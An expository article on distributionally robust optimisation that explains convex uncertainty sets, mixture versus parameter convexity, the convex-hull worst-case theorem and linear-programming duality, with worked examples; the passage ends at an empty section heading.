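# Convex uncertainty sets over distribution shifts in distributionally robust optimisation

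## Worst-case training over a set of possible distributions

Distributionally robust optimisation (DRO) chooses a model, or any other decision, when the probability distribution of future data is uncertain. Ordinary training minimises the average loss on the training data, whereas DRO minimises the largest expected loss over a set of distributions called the uncertainty set. This set usually contains the training distribution and the altered versions of it that the modeller thinks possible. Operations researchers first used DRO for problems such as inventory, and machine-learning researchers now apply it to models whose data change between training and use. When the uncertainty set is convex, which roughly means that it has no dents or gaps, standard software can often find the worst case.

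### Expected loss and what an average conceals

A probability distribution describes how likely each possible data point is. A training set is a sample from one distribution, and a distribution shift occurs when the data at deployment come from another. The distribution of inputs may change (covariate shift), or the frequency of each answer may change (label shift). *WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) collects ten datasets with shifts that arise in practice, including tissue slides from a hospital outside the training set and photographs from new wildlife cameras. It models the data as a mixture of domains, such as hospitals or regions, each with its own distribution $P_d$ and weight $q_d$, so that $P=\sum_d q_d P_d$. The weights differ between training and test, and some domains may have zero weight in training and appear only at test time.

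Let $z$ stand for a data point, usually an input together with its correct answer, and $\theta$ for the parameters of a model. The loss $\ell(\theta;z)$ measures how badly the model does on $z$. Averaging it over a distribution $P$, with each point weighted by its probability, gives the expected loss $\mathbb{E}_P[\ell(\theta;Z)]$. The modeller rarely knows $P$ and has only $n$ samples from it, so the usual procedure, empirical risk minimisation (ERM), replaces the expectation with the average over the sample:

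$$\min_\theta \; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ell(\theta;z_i).$$

For a given model and a large sample, this average is close to the expected loss under the training distribution, but it can be far from the expected loss under a different distribution.

Average accuracy can hide poor accuracy on part of the data. Koh and colleagues describe a model that classifies land use from satellite images with an accuracy of 55.3% in the Americas and 32.8% in Africa. On a test set with nine American images for every African one, its accuracy would be about 53%, close to the American figure. On African images alone, the same model's accuracy would be about 20 percentage points lower.

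Sometimes the training source contains no sign of the problem. *What Does 99% Accuracy Measure?* (Verma, 2026) audited a popular collection of real and fake news articles in which all the real ones come from a single newswire. A simple word-count classifier scored 0.9905 on F1, a measure that combines precision and recall and has a maximum of 1. On articles about topics absent from training, the score fell to 0.8067. Most of that fall occurred because the new topics had a different balance of real and fake articles, and the classifier's cut-off suited the old one. Restoring the balance brought F1 back to 0.9427. The classifier was still worse at ranking fake articles above real ones on the new topics. A larger neural model lost more of this ability, and its F1 of 0.9995 on held-out articles from the training topics gave no warning of the loss. The problem also affects the choice between models.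 Marzyeh Ghassemi of MIT, quoted in *Why it's critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine-learning metrics* (Jarvis, 2026), reports that the best model on average can be the worst one for 6 to 75 percent of the data in a new setting.

### The DRO problem and its two neighbours

DRO changes the quantity that training minimises. Write $\mathcal{U}$ for the uncertainty set (much of the literature says "ambiguity set"). The problem is

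$$\min_\theta \; \max_{Q\in\mathcal{U}} \; \mathbb{E}_Q[\ell(\theta;Z)].$$

The inner part holds the model fixed and finds the distribution in $\mathcal{U}$ that maximises the model's expected loss. This maximum is the model's worst-case risk. (Strictly, it should be a supremum, since $\mathcal{U}$ may not contain a distribution that attains it.) The outer part picks the model with the smallest worst-case risk. If the deployment distribution belongs to $\mathcal{U}$, the model's expected loss there is guaranteed not to exceed its worst-case risk. This guarantee does not cover distributions outside the set.

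The set has to be large enough to contain the distribution that matters. In *Data-driven distributionally robust optimization using the Wasserstein metric*, Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn (2017) add that it should exclude pathological distributions, which would make the decision needlessly cautious. They also say that the set should be easy to describe from data and lead to a problem that off-the-shelf software can solve. These requirements are in tension. Convexity mainly helps make the problem solvable, through duality and minimax theorems that turn the inner maximisation into a tractable problem.

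DRO contains two older problems as special cases, and Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann (2024) state all three together in *Distributionally Robust Optimization*. Stochastic optimisation minimises the expected loss $\mathbb{E}_P[\ell(\theta;Z)]$ under a single known distribution $P$. Robust optimisation uses no probabilities and minimises $\max_{z\in\mathcal{Z}}\ell(\theta;z)$, the loss on the worst data point in a set $\mathcal{Z}$. DRO minimises the largest expected loss over the distributions in $\mathcal{U}$. If $\mathcal{U}$ contains only $P$, this is stochastic optimisation; with the training sample in place of $P$, it is ERM, as *Causal Robustness from Synthetic Environments* (2026) notes for squared loss. If $\mathcal{U}$ contains every distribution on $\mathcal{Z}$, DRO is robust optimisation, because an average of losses can't exceed the largest of them, and a distribution that puts all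 its probability on the worst point reaches that value.

In 1958 Herbert Scarf studied how many papers a newsvendor should order when only the mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ of demand are known. He sought the order with the lowest worst-case expected cost over all distributions with that mean and standard deviation. With unit costs $c$ for ordering, $p$ for leftover stock and $t$ for shortage, Zhu, Zhang and Ye (2006), in *Newsvendor Optimization with Limited Distribution Information*, give Scarf's answer as $\mu+\frac{\sigma}{2}\left(\sqrt{\frac{t-c}{p+c}}-\sqrt{\frac{p+c}{t-c}}\right)$. In one of their examples, with mean demand 900 and standard deviation 122, the formula gives an order of 915 papers, compared with 919 if demand is known to be normal. Robust optimisation came later. Soyster (1973), in *Convex Programming with Set-Inclusive Constraints and Applications to Inexact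 Linear Programming*, defined the permitted decisions by requiring one convex set to lie inside another. The idea received little attention until the late 1990s, when work such as Ben-Tal and Nemirovski's *Robust Convex Optimization* (1998) showed that many convex problems remain tractable, exactly or approximately, under ellipsoidal uncertainty sets. Early DRO mostly followed Scarf in describing distributions by their moments, such as means and variances. But very different distributions can share the same moments, so these sets still contain implausible distributions however much data is collected. From about 2013, as Kuhn and colleagues recount, researchers turned to neighbourhoods of a reference distribution, usually the training sample. Some measured closeness by a divergence, which compares the probabilities that two distributions give to the same points. Others used the Wasserstein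 distance, the least average distance that probability mass must move to turn one distribution into the other. Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn showed that for many losses the worst case over a Wasserstein ball is a finite convex program, whereas earlier methods had relied on a computationally intensive search that was not guaranteed to find the optimum.

### Convex sets of distributions

A set is convex if it contains the line segment between any two of its points. For distributions $P$ and $Q$, that segment consists of the mixtures $(1-\lambda)P+\lambda Q$ with $\lambda$ between 0 and 1. Sampling from such a mixture means drawing from $Q$ with probability $\lambda$ and from $P$ otherwise. Mixing leaves the data points themselves unchanged, so if $P$ always yields 0 and $Q$ always yields 1, every mixture yields only zeros and ones.

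Scarf's set is convex. If two demand distributions both have mean 900 and standard deviation 122, then so does every mixture of them, because mixing them leaves the averages of demand and of squared demand unchanged.

If an elastic band is stretched around a few nails in a board, the region inside the band is the convex hull of the nails, the smallest convex set that contains them all. The convex hull of finitely many points is a polytope. Equivalently, a polytope is a bounded set defined by finitely many linear inequalities, here one for each straight edge. Its corners are called vertices, or extreme points, and no vertex is a mixture of other points in the set. A nail well inside the band is in the hull but is not a vertex. If each nail represents the distribution of one subgroup, such as the patients of one hospital, then every point inside the band represents a population that combines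 the hospitals in some proportion. Scarf's set is also convex, but like a disc it has infinitely many vertices, so it is not a polytope.

### An example with two groups

Suppose the data come from two groups. The target value is always 0 in one and always 1 in the other, and the group with target 1 makes up 10% of the training data. The model is a single number $\theta$, its prediction for everyone, and the loss is the squared error. If the share of the group with target 1 is $q$, the expected loss is

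$$(1-q)\,\theta^2+q\,(1-\theta)^2=(\theta-q)^2+q(1-q).$$

The term $q(1-q)$ is the loss that even someone who knows $q$ would incur, and $(\theta-q)^2$ is the extra loss from predicting $\theta$ instead of $q$.

ERM sets $\theta=0.1$, which gives an expected loss of 0.09. The loss is 0.01 in the large group and 0.81 in the small one.

When the uncertainty set contains every mixture of the two groups, as in Group DRO with known subgroups, it is a segment whose endpoints are the two pure groups. For a fixed $\theta$ the expected loss is linear in $q$, so its maximum lies at an endpoint, and the worst-case risk is the larger of $\theta^2$ and $(1-\theta)^2$. This risk is smallest at $\theta=0.5$, where both equal 0.25. Robust optimisation over single data points gives the same answer here because 0 and 1 are the only possible target values.

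A modeller who trusts the share to stay between 5% and 30% can use a shorter segment. For any $\theta$ below 0.5 the worst case is then $q=0.3$, and the worst-case risk is $(\theta-0.3)^2+0.21$. The best choice is $\theta=0.3$, with a worst-case risk of 0.21. (From 0.5 upwards the worst-case risk is at least 0.25, so nothing better lies there.)

| Prediction | Best when the set allows | Loss at the training mixture | Worst loss, share 5–30% | Worst loss, any share |
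|---|---|---|---|---|
| θ = 0.1 | only the training mixture (ERM) | 0.09 | 0.25 | 0.81 |
| θ = 0.3 | shares from 5% to 30% | 0.13 | 0.21 | 0.49 |
| θ = 0.5 | every mixture | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

Training over the widest set gives $\theta=0.5$, whose risk is the same for all group proportions, but this nearly triples the loss on the training mixture. If the share stays between 5% and 30%, its worst-case risk is no better than ERM's. The narrower set gives a better trade-off, though perhaps not an obviously good one. Moving $\theta$ from 0.1 to 0.3 raises the loss by 0.04 at the training mixture and lowers it by 0.04 at a share of 30%, and ERM remains the better choice for any share below 20%, which is more than half of the permitted range. DRO attaches no probabilities to the distributions in its set, so someone with good reason to expect shares near 10% should probably stay with ERM.

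Worst-case loss may not be the right thing to minimise. Zhu and colleagues call Scarf's solution "quite pessimistic" and discuss regret, the gap between a decision's loss and the lowest loss attainable if the true distribution were known. In the two-group example, regret is $(\theta-q)^2$. Over shares from 5% to 30%, maximum regret is smallest at the midpoint, $\theta=0.175$, and is lower for ERM (0.04) than for the DRO answer (0.0625). The DRO answer is fitted to the 30% mixture partly because that mixture is hard for every model. *Unification and Optimization of Robust Supervised Learning* (2026) describes a different way to soften the criterion, by requiring robustness to most perturbations instead of all of them.

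If the share leaves the set and reaches 60%, ERM has a loss of 0.49 and $\theta=0.3$ a loss of 0.33, which is still an improvement on ERM but well above the 0.21 guaranteed within the set. *Statistical Properties of Robust Learning under Distributional Shifts* (Li, Mao and colleagues, 2026) proves bounds with a similar pattern for Wasserstein balls, on a model's excess loss under the deployment distribution. For ERM, the bound grows with the distance from the training distribution to the deployment distribution, whereas for DRO it grows only with the distance from the nearest member of the ball to the deployment distribution, but includes a penalty that rises with the ball's radius. These are upper bounds, so they show where protection can come from but don't prove that DRO does better than ERM in a given case.

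The modeller must also choose the radius of an uncertainty ball. Li and colleagues see no principled way to do this without some knowledge of the shift, and their comparisons assume that the modeller knows either the shift's size or its direction. A ball can express the size of a shift but, as *Causal Robustness from Synthetic Environments* points out, it contains no model of how the shift arises. Shrinking the ball to make training less conservative may exclude the shifts that matter.

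## How a shift is parameterised, and in which sense the set is convex

In the two-group example a single number, the share $q$, described every shift. Most shifts need more numbers. Thams, Oberst and Sontag (2022), in *Evaluating Robustness to Dataset Shift via Parametric Robustness Sets*, index each shifted distribution $P_\delta$ by a vector $\delta$, the shift parameter. It ranges over a set $\Delta$ that contains 0, and $\delta=0$ gives the training distribution. The uncertainty set is then $\mathcal{U}=\{P_\delta:\delta\in\Delta\}$, and the worst-case risk of a model is

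$$\max_{\delta\in\Delta}\;\mathbb{E}_{P_\delta}[\ell(\theta;Z)].$$

The running example is a model that diagnoses a disease from a patient's age, whether a doctor ordered a laboratory test, and the result of any test. A test order is evidence of disease, so the model may fail when the testing policy changes. The shift parameter has two entries, $\delta_0$ for healthy patients and $\delta_1$ for sick ones. Each entry raises or lowers the log-odds of a test for its group, where a probability $p$ has log-odds $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$. The rest of the population's description stays the same.

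The set $\Delta$ can be convex when the set of distributions is not.

### Five ways to write down a shift

Expected loss is always linear in the distribution itself. For any $P$, $Q$ and $\lambda$ between 0 and 1,

$$\mathbb{E}_{(1-\lambda)P+\lambda Q}[\ell]=(1-\lambda)\,\mathbb{E}_P[\ell]+\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_Q[\ell].$$

Whether it is also linear in the shift parameter depends on how the parameter enters the distribution. (Linear here allows a constant term.)

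| Coordinate | What it does to the training distribution | Is expected loss linear in it? |
|---|---|---|
| Density ratio $w(z)$ | Multiplies the probability of each point $z$ by $w(z)$ | Yes |
| Mixture weights $q_1,\dots,q_K$ | Combines known distributions as $\sum_k q_kP_k$ | Yes |
| Movement $\delta$ of the data points | Replaces each $z$ by $z+\delta$ | Only if the loss is linear in $z$ |
| Moments $m$ | Allows any distribution whose chosen averages, such as those of $z$ and $z^2$, equal $m$ | Only if the loss is a linear combination of the averaged functions |
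| Mechanism parameters $\delta$ | Changes one conditional distribution, such as the chance of a test given age and disease | Usually not |

If a density ratio $w$ describes the shift, the expected loss is $\mathbb{E}_P[w(Z)\,\ell(\theta;Z)]$, a reweighted average over the training distribution $P$. Anything with zero probability in training therefore still has zero probability after the shift. The divergence balls of the previous section can be parameterised this way. Kuhn and colleagues show that a divergence is a convex function of the distribution, so the ball is a convex set.

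A movement $\delta$ shifts the data point inside the loss, so the expected loss becomes $\mathbb{E}_P[\ell(\theta;Z+\delta)]$. If the loss is concave in the data point, this expectation is concave in $\delta$, and maximising it over the convex set $\Delta$ is a standard convex problem. If the loss is convex in the data point, the maximum lies at the edge of $\Delta$ and may be hard to find when $\delta$ has many entries. This is why Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn assume, for their finite convex program, that the loss is the maximum of finitely many concave functions of the data point.

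The modeller can also describe a movement by a coupling, a joint distribution of starting points and destinations, and the expected loss is linear in the coupling. A coupling may split one point's probability among several destinations instead of sending it all to one. Kuhn and colleagues define the Wasserstein distance and its relatives by minimising the average transport cost over couplings. The drawback is that a coupling between $n$ data points and $k$ possible destinations has $nk$ entries.

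Unlike the other coordinates, moments don't determine the distribution. They do determine the worst expected loss among all distributions with moments $m$, and this is a concave function of $m$. To see this, take a distribution with moments $m_1$ and another with moments $m_2$, each with expected loss at or near the worst for its moments. Their mixture has the averaged moments and the averaged expected loss, so the worst expected loss at the averaged moments is at least that average.

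Suppose that the mechanism parameter $\delta_0$ controls how often doctors test healthy patients, with a rate of 12% at $\delta_0=0$ and 50% at $\delta_0=2$. At the midpoint, $\delta_0=1$, the rate is 27%, but pooling equal numbers of healthy patients from clinics at the two ends gives 31%. The testing rate is not linear in $\delta_0$, so the expected loss generally isn't either. Thams and colleagues plot the expected loss of one fixed model against $\delta_0$ and $\delta_1$ and obtain a surface that is not concave, so a local search may miss the worst shift. If the testing rates themselves were the parameters, the expected loss would be linear in them, provided that no other mechanism shifted at the same time.

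### Averaging parameters and mixing distributions

A set of distributions has mixture convexity if it contains every mixture of its members. A parameterised family has parameter convexity if its set of allowed parameters $\Delta$ is convex, so that any weighted average of two allowed parameters is also allowed. These properties coincide for density ratios and mixture weights, because averaging those parameters mixes the distributions. For other parameterisations, the two properties usually differ.

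Let $N(\delta,1)$ be the normal distribution with mean $\delta$ and variance 1, and let $\delta$ range over the convex interval $[-2,2]$. The midpoint of the interval, $\delta=0$, gives $N(0,1)$, which has one peak, at 0. An equal mixture of $N(-2,1)$ and $N(2,1)$ also has mean 0, but it has two peaks, near −2 and 2. No normal distribution has two peaks, so the mixture lies outside the family. The family therefore has parameter convexity but not mixture convexity.

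Each of the other coordinates gives one of the same two midpoints. Starting from $N(0,1)$, moving every point right by 2 and moving every point left by 2 average to no movement, which leaves $N(0,1)$ unchanged. The two corresponding couplings average to one that sends half of each point's probability right by 2 and half left by 2, which gives the two-peaked mixture. The density ratio of $N(\delta,1)$ to $N(0,1)$ is $\exp(\delta x-\delta^2/2)$, and averaging the ratios for $\delta=-2$ and $\delta=2$ also gives this mixture.

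*Non-concave stochastic optimal control in finite discrete time under model uncertainty* (2024) allows both kinds of set in problems with decisions over several periods. The sets can be Wasserstein balls, which have mixture convexity, or parametric families, for which the paper requires a convex parameter set in each period.

Adding all mixtures to the normal family gives its convex hull, but the hull is not a polytope because it has infinitely many extreme points. Each member of the hull is the distribution obtained by drawing a mean $D$ from the interval and then drawing from $N(D,1)$, so its variance is $1+\mathrm{Var}(D)$. If $N(\delta,1)$ is a mixture of two members of the hull, its variance of 1 forces $\mathrm{Var}(D)=0$, so $D$ always equals $\delta$ and both members are $N(\delta,1)$ itself. Every $N(\delta,1)$ is therefore an extreme point of the hull, including those with $\delta$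 in the middle of the interval, even though the interval is itself a polytope with only two vertices.

Where the worst case lies therefore depends on the loss. If the loss is $x^2$, its expectation under $N(\delta,1)$ is $\delta^2+1$, which rises from 1 in the middle of the interval to 5 at the ends. If the loss is instead 1 when $x$ is within 0.5 of 0, and 0 otherwise, its expectation is the probability that $x$ falls in that band, which is 0.383 at $\delta=0$ and 0.061 at either end. Checking only the ends would find the worst case for the first loss but understate it more than sixfold for the second. Checking the vertices of $\Delta$ is enough when the expected loss is convex in $\delta$. For translations, this holds whenever the loss is convex in $x$, which is true of $x^2$ but not of the band loss.

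### The worst case over a convex hull

Mixture convexity never raises the worst-case risk if the modeller obtains it by taking the convex hull. Let $\mathcal{S}$ be any set of distributions and $\mathrm{conv}(\mathcal{S})$ its hull. Then, for every model $\theta$ whose expected losses are finite,

$$\sup_{Q\in\mathrm{conv}(\mathcal{S})}\mathbb{E}_Q[\ell(\theta;Z)]=\sup_{P\in\mathcal{S}}\mathbb{E}_P[\ell(\theta;Z)].$$

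Any $Q$ in the hull of $\mathcal{S}$ can be written as $\sum_k\lambda_kP_k$, with each $P_k$ in $\mathcal{S}$ and nonnegative weights $\lambda_k$ that sum to 1. By linearity, its expected loss is $\sum_k\lambda_k\mathbb{E}_{P_k}[\ell]$. A weighted average can't exceed its largest term, so no $Q$ in the hull has a higher expected loss than the worst case over $\mathcal{S}$. The hull also contains $\mathcal{S}$, so its worst case can't be lower, and the two are equal.

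The proof does not require the loss to be convex, $\mathcal{S}$ can be any size, and the result also holds for continuous mixtures. Because the equality holds for every $\theta$, training over the convex hull selects the same models as training over the original set.

Adding mixtures of the distributions in an uncertainty set never changes the worst expected loss, but adding distributions with intermediate parameter values can raise it. Take $N(-2,1)$ and $N(2,1)$, with a loss of 1 when $|x| \le 0.5$ and 0 otherwise. The worst expected loss is 0.061, and it stays the same when all mixtures of the two are added. Adding $N(\delta,1)$ for every $\delta$ between $-2$ and $2$ raises it to 0.383. Including these intermediate translations may be right if they are plausible, but it is a further assumption about which shifts can occur.

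Imprecise probability theory represents uncertainty about a distribution by a set of distributions, called a credal set, which is usually assumed to be closed (containing its own limits) and convex. The upper prevision of a quantity is its largest expectation over the set, so a model's worst-case risk is the upper prevision of its loss. Replacing a set with its convex hull doesn't change the largest or smallest expectation, so requiring convexity loses nothing when only those expectations matter.

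### Convex sets larger than the hull

The equality applies only to the convex hull. A larger convex set can raise the worst-case risk, but modellers often use one because the hull is hard to describe.

Bounds on the variance are a common reason why a set of distributions is not convex even though its set of allowed parameters is. For example, the set of all distributions with mean between 0 and 1 and variance at most 0.1 is not convex, although the allowed pairs of mean and variance form a rectangle. It contains the point masses at 0 and 1, which have variance 0, but not their equal mixture, which has variance 1/4. Scarf's set avoids this problem because it fixes the mean.

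Dienstbier, Liers and colleagues (2023), in *Safe Mixed-Integer Approximation for Non-Convex Distributional Robustness with Univariate Indicator Functions*, replace such a variance bound with a linear condition. For a mean between $\mu_-$ and $\mu_+$ and a variance of at most $\sigma^2$, they require

$$\mathbb{E}[x^2]-(\mu_-+\mu_+)\,\mathbb{E}[x]+\mu_-\mu_+\le\sigma^2.$$

Every distribution that satisfies the original bounds also satisfies this condition. The new set is larger, but the variance of its members exceeds $\sigma^2$ by at most $\left(\frac{\mu_+-\mu_-}{2}\right)^2$. In the example with means between 0 and 1, the variance could reach 0.35 instead of 0.1.

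Dienstbier and colleagues also use an envelope, a curve that the density may not exceed. For mixtures of normal distributions whose mean varies over an interval, their envelope follows the leftmost bell curve up to its peak, stays level across the interval and follows the rightmost bell curve down. They truncate the normal distributions to a bounded range, but the calculation is simpler without truncation.

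For the family $N(\delta,1)$ with $\delta$ between −2 and 2, the worst expected value of $x^2$ over the hull is 5. Under the envelope alone it is 8.19, because the parts of the envelope beyond −2 and 2 have a combined area of exactly 1, so a distribution can place all its probability there. With $\mu_-=-2$, $\mu_+=2$ and $\sigma^2=1$, the linear condition reduces to $\mathbb{E}[x^2]\le5$, which brings the worst case back to 5. For the band loss, the worst case is 0.383 over the hull and 0.399 under the envelope, and adding the linear condition does not lower the envelope's value. How much a larger convex set raises the worst case therefore depends heavily on the loss.

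Some bounds on means and covariances do give convex sets without relaxation. Kuhn and colleagues write moment sets in terms of raw moments, the averages of the variables and of their products. Raw moments are linear in the distribution, so a convex set of them always gives a convex set of distributions. The Gelbrich set, whose convexity is less obvious, contains all distributions whose mean and covariance lie within a distance $r$ of estimated values. Converting covariances into raw moments is a quadratic operation, which would normally destroy convexity, but *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2019) shows that this set, there called the Gelbrich hull, is convex.

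The reason is visible for a single variable. With estimated mean $\hat\mu$ and standard deviation $\hat\sigma$, the condition is $(\mu-\hat\mu)^2+(\sigma-\hat\sigma)^2\le r^2$. Writing $M=\mu^2+\sigma^2$ for the average of $z^2$ turns it into

$$M-2\hat\mu\mu-2\hat\sigma\sqrt{M-\mu^2}+\hat\mu^2+\hat\sigma^2\le r^2.$$

The square root is a concave function of $\mu$ and $M$ together, and it enters with a minus sign, so the left side is convex. The rectangle of means and variances did not give a convex set of distributions because it didn't allow for the extra variance that comes from mixing distributions with different means, whereas the Gelbrich condition does.

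### Regret and averaged predictions

The hull result extends beyond expected loss. Freni, Fries and colleagues (2026), in *Maximum Risk Minimization with Random Forests*, prove it for regret under squared error when the data come from finitely many environments, such as sites or time periods. For a predictor $f$ from a class $\mathcal{F}$, regret under $P$ is

$$\mathbb{E}_P[\ell(f;Z)]-\inf_{g\in\mathcal{F}}\mathbb{E}_P[\ell(g;Z)].$$

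Regret is a predictor's expected loss minus the lowest expected loss that any predictor $g$ can attain. Under a mixture of environments, the first term is the weighted average of its values in the separate environments. The second term is at least the corresponding weighted average, because the same $g$ must be used in every environment. The regret under the mixture is therefore at most the weighted average of the separate regrets. Regret is thus convex in the distribution, so its maximum over all mixtures equals its maximum over the environments. The argument does not depend on using squared error.

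The regret in the two-group example, $(\theta-q)^2$, is convex in $q$, so it too is largest at one end of the range of shares.

Freni and colleagues also prove a guarantee that covers more than mixtures. It assumes that the inputs have the same distribution everywhere, and that the average answer for each input in a new environment is a weighted average of those in the training environments. This is parameter convexity, with the average answers as parameters. Like $N(0,1)$ in the earlier example, the new environment has means that lie in between but lacks the extra spread of a mixture. Squared error is convex in these average answers, so the worst regret still occurs in a training environment, provided that $\mathcal{F}$ contains all the weighted averages. For the same to hold for squared error itself, the noise must also have the same variance everywhere. Otherwise a new environment could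 have the same average answers as the noisiest training environment but more noise.

### Variance, quantiles and ratios

If a modeller wants to limit the variance of the loss instead of its expectation, replacing the set with its convex hull can change the worst case. For the two point masses above, the worst variance rises from 0 over the pair to 1/4 over their mixtures. Wang and Wu (2022), in *Quasi-convexity in mixtures for generalized rank-dependent functions*, point out that variance is concave when distributions are mixed but convex when outcomes are. Holding half of each of two risky investments reduces variability through diversification, whereas choosing at random between two distributions adds variability.

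Conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average loss over the worst fraction $\alpha$ of the data, can also rise when distributions are mixed. With $\alpha=0.2$, the CVaR is 5 if the loss is 10 on a tenth of the data and 0 on the rest, and it is also 5 if the loss is 5 everywhere. In an equal mixture of these two distributions, 5% of the data have a loss of 10 and the next-worst 15% have a loss of 5, so the CVaR is 6.25. *An axiomatic foundation for optimized certainty equivalents* (2026) proves that a class of risk measures is convex in outcomes and concave in mixtures. For such measures the hull theorem can fail, and a modeller who replaces a set with its hull may be guarding against a worse case than intended.

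The theorem holds for a criterion $\rho$, whatever the set, exactly when a mixture never scores worse than the worse of its two ingredients:

$$\rho\big((1-\lambda)P+\lambda Q\big)\le\max\{\rho(P),\rho(Q)\}.$$

Wang and Wu call this quasi-convexity in mixtures. If the condition fails for some $P$ and $Q$, the set containing just those two is a counterexample. Quantiles of the loss, such as the median, satisfy the condition even though they are not convex in mixtures.

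Ratios of expectations also satisfy it if their denominators are positive. This conflicts with a remark by Fries, Reichstein and colleagues (2026) in *Worst-case low-rank approximations*, which studies principal component analysis (summarising many variables by a few directions) on data from several domains. Some of their criteria divide by the total variance of the data, so that domains with unusually large or small variance don't dominate. They observe that such a ratio is not linear in mixtures, and conclude that the usual Group DRO guarantee over mixtures of the domains no longer holds.

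The ratio is indeed not linear, but the guarantee survives. Let $A_k$ and $B_k>0$ be the numerator and denominator in domain $k$. For a mixture with weights $q_k$,

$$\frac{\sum_k q_kA_k}{\sum_k q_kB_k}=\sum_k r_k\,\frac{A_k}{B_k},\qquad r_k=\frac{q_kB_k}{\sum_j q_jB_j}.$$

The new weights $r_k$ are non-negative and add up to 1, so the mixture's ratio is a weighted average of the domains' ratios and can't exceed the largest. For example, if a summary leaves an error of 1 out of a total variance of 2 in one domain and 3 out of 12 in another, the ratios are 0.5 and 0.25. The equal mixture has a ratio of 4/14, or about 0.29, which lies between the two but differs from their plain average of 0.375. For the normalised regret, the numerator is convex instead of linear, so the mixture's value is at most the weighted average and again can't exceed the largest domain value.

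A theorem in the same paper also implies the guarantee. Fries and colleagues prove that their normalised criteria have the same worst case over the source domains as over a much larger set, which contains every zero-mean distribution whose covariance matrix, divided by its total variance, is a weighted average of the source matrices, each divided by its own total variance. Every mixture of the source domains is in this set, with the weights $r_k$ above. The guarantee therefore holds for these ratios, even though the standard proof by linearity does not apply to them.

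The same identity applies to F1, the measure used in the audit of news articles. For a fixed classifier, $1-\mathrm{F1}$ is the number of errors divided by the number of errors plus twice the number of correctly flagged articles. If this denominator is positive in each group, the lowest F1 over all mixtures of the known groups equals the lowest F1 among the individual groups.

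## Why convex sets and polytopes make the worst case computable

Suppose the uncertainty set contains mixtures $\sum_k q_kP_k$ of $K$ known distributions, such as the patients of $K$ hospitals. A model's expected loss at hospital $k$ is $L_k(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{P_k}[\ell(\theta;Z)]$, and $L(\theta)$ is the vector of these losses. A mixture with weights $q$ has expected loss $q^\top L(\theta)$, and the inner problem of DRO is to find the allowed weights that maximise this loss. Density ratios fit the same notation, with one weight for each data point instead of each hospital.

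### The worst mixture for a fixed model

When linear inequalities describe the allowed weights, the inner problem is

$$\max_q\; q^\top L(\theta)\quad\text{subject to}\quad Aq\le b,\quad q\ge 0,\quad \mathbf{1}^\top q=1.$$

Each row of $Aq\le b$ limits the shares, for instance by capping one hospital's share, and the other two conditions make the entries of $q$ proportions. With $\theta$ fixed, $L(\theta)$ is a list of numbers, so the objective and the constraints are linear in $q$. The problem is therefore a linear programme, which standard software solves reliably even with very many variables.

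A linear programme over a polytope always has a solution at a vertex because, by the hull theorem, every allowed $q$ is a mixture of vertices. Suppose three hospitals have losses 0.9, 0.5 and 0.2, and no hospital may supply more than half of the patients. The allowed weights form a triangle, and at each vertex two hospitals each supply half of the patients. The worst vertex combines the hospitals with losses 0.9 and 0.5, which gives an expected loss of 0.7.

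Vertices also tend to have few non-zero entries, which can simplify the worst case even over an infinite family of distributions. Chen, Fattahi and Shafiee (2026), in *Oracle-Based Distributionally Robust Optimization under Optimal Transport Ambiguity Sets*, consider all distributions reachable from $N$ data points within a transport budget. If the loss is the maximum of finitely many concave functions of the data point, each data point needs only finitely many destinations. Once these are fixed, choosing how much probability to send to each is a linear programme with $N+1$ constraints. One constraint per data point ensures that all its probability is assigned, and one more enforces the budget. A vertex of this programme has at most $N+1$ non-zero variables, so some worst-case distribution has at most $N+1$ points. This distribution splits the probability of at most one data point between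 two destinations.

### From min-max to a single minimisation

The full DRO problem still has a maximisation inside a minimisation. Duality replaces the inner maximum with the smallest of a family of upper bounds. Take any vector $\lambda\ge0$, with one entry for each inequality in $Aq\le b$, and any number $\nu$ such that $A^\top\lambda+\nu\mathbf{1}\ge L(\theta)$. Then, for every allowed $q$,

$$L(\theta)^\top q\;\le\;(A^\top\lambda+\nu\mathbf{1})^\top q\;=\;\lambda^\top Aq+\nu\;\le\;b^\top\lambda+\nu.$$

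The step on the left holds because $q\ge0$, the equality because the weights sum to 1, and the step on the right because $Aq\le b$ and $\lambda\ge0$. Finding the smallest such bound is the dual problem:

$$\min_{\lambda,\nu}\; b^\top\lambda+\nu\quad\text{subject to}\quad A^\top\lambda+\nu\mathbf{1}\ge L(\theta),\quad \lambda\ge0.$$

By the duality theorem of linear programming, this minimum equals the worst-case risk exactly, provided that at least one $q$ satisfies the constraints.

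In the hospital example, $A$ is the identity matrix and every entry of $b$ is 0.5. The values $\nu=0.5$ and $\lambda=(0.4,0,0)$ satisfy the dual constraints and give a bound of $0.5\times0.4+0.5=0.7$. A mixture with expected loss 0.7 exists, so 0.7 is the exact worst case. The entries of $\lambda$ also measure how much each cap affects the worst case. If the modeller lets the hospital with loss 0.9 supply 60% of the patients instead of 50%, the worst case rises by $0.4\times0.1=0.04$. Loosening the cap on either of the other two hospitals does not change the worst case.

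Because the dual is a minimisation, it merges with the search for the model:

$$\min_{\theta,\lambda,\nu}\; b^\top\lambda+\nu\quad\text{subject to}\quad A^\top\lambda+\nu\mathbf{1}\ge L(\theta),\quad \lambda\ge0.$$

If each $L_k$ is convex in $\theta$, this is a convex problem, so every local minimum is a global one. For a linear model with absolute error it is again a linear programme, and for squared error it has convex quadratic constraints. If the set contains every mixture, as in Group DRO, $A$ and $\lambda$ drop out and the problem is to minimise $\nu$ subject to $\nu\ge L_k(\theta)$ for every $k$. Any $\lambda$ and $\nu$ that satisfy the constraints give an upper bound on the model's worst-case risk, so a solver's result can be useful even if it stops early.

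If the loss is convex in $\theta$, the worst-case risk is too, even when the uncertainty set is not convex. This is because the maximum of any family of convex functions, even an infinite one, is convex (Duchi, 2020, *Tutorial*). The convexity of the set matters for the inner maximisation over distributions, where it allows a dual problem with the same value as the maximum.

### Curved sets and infinitely many outcomes

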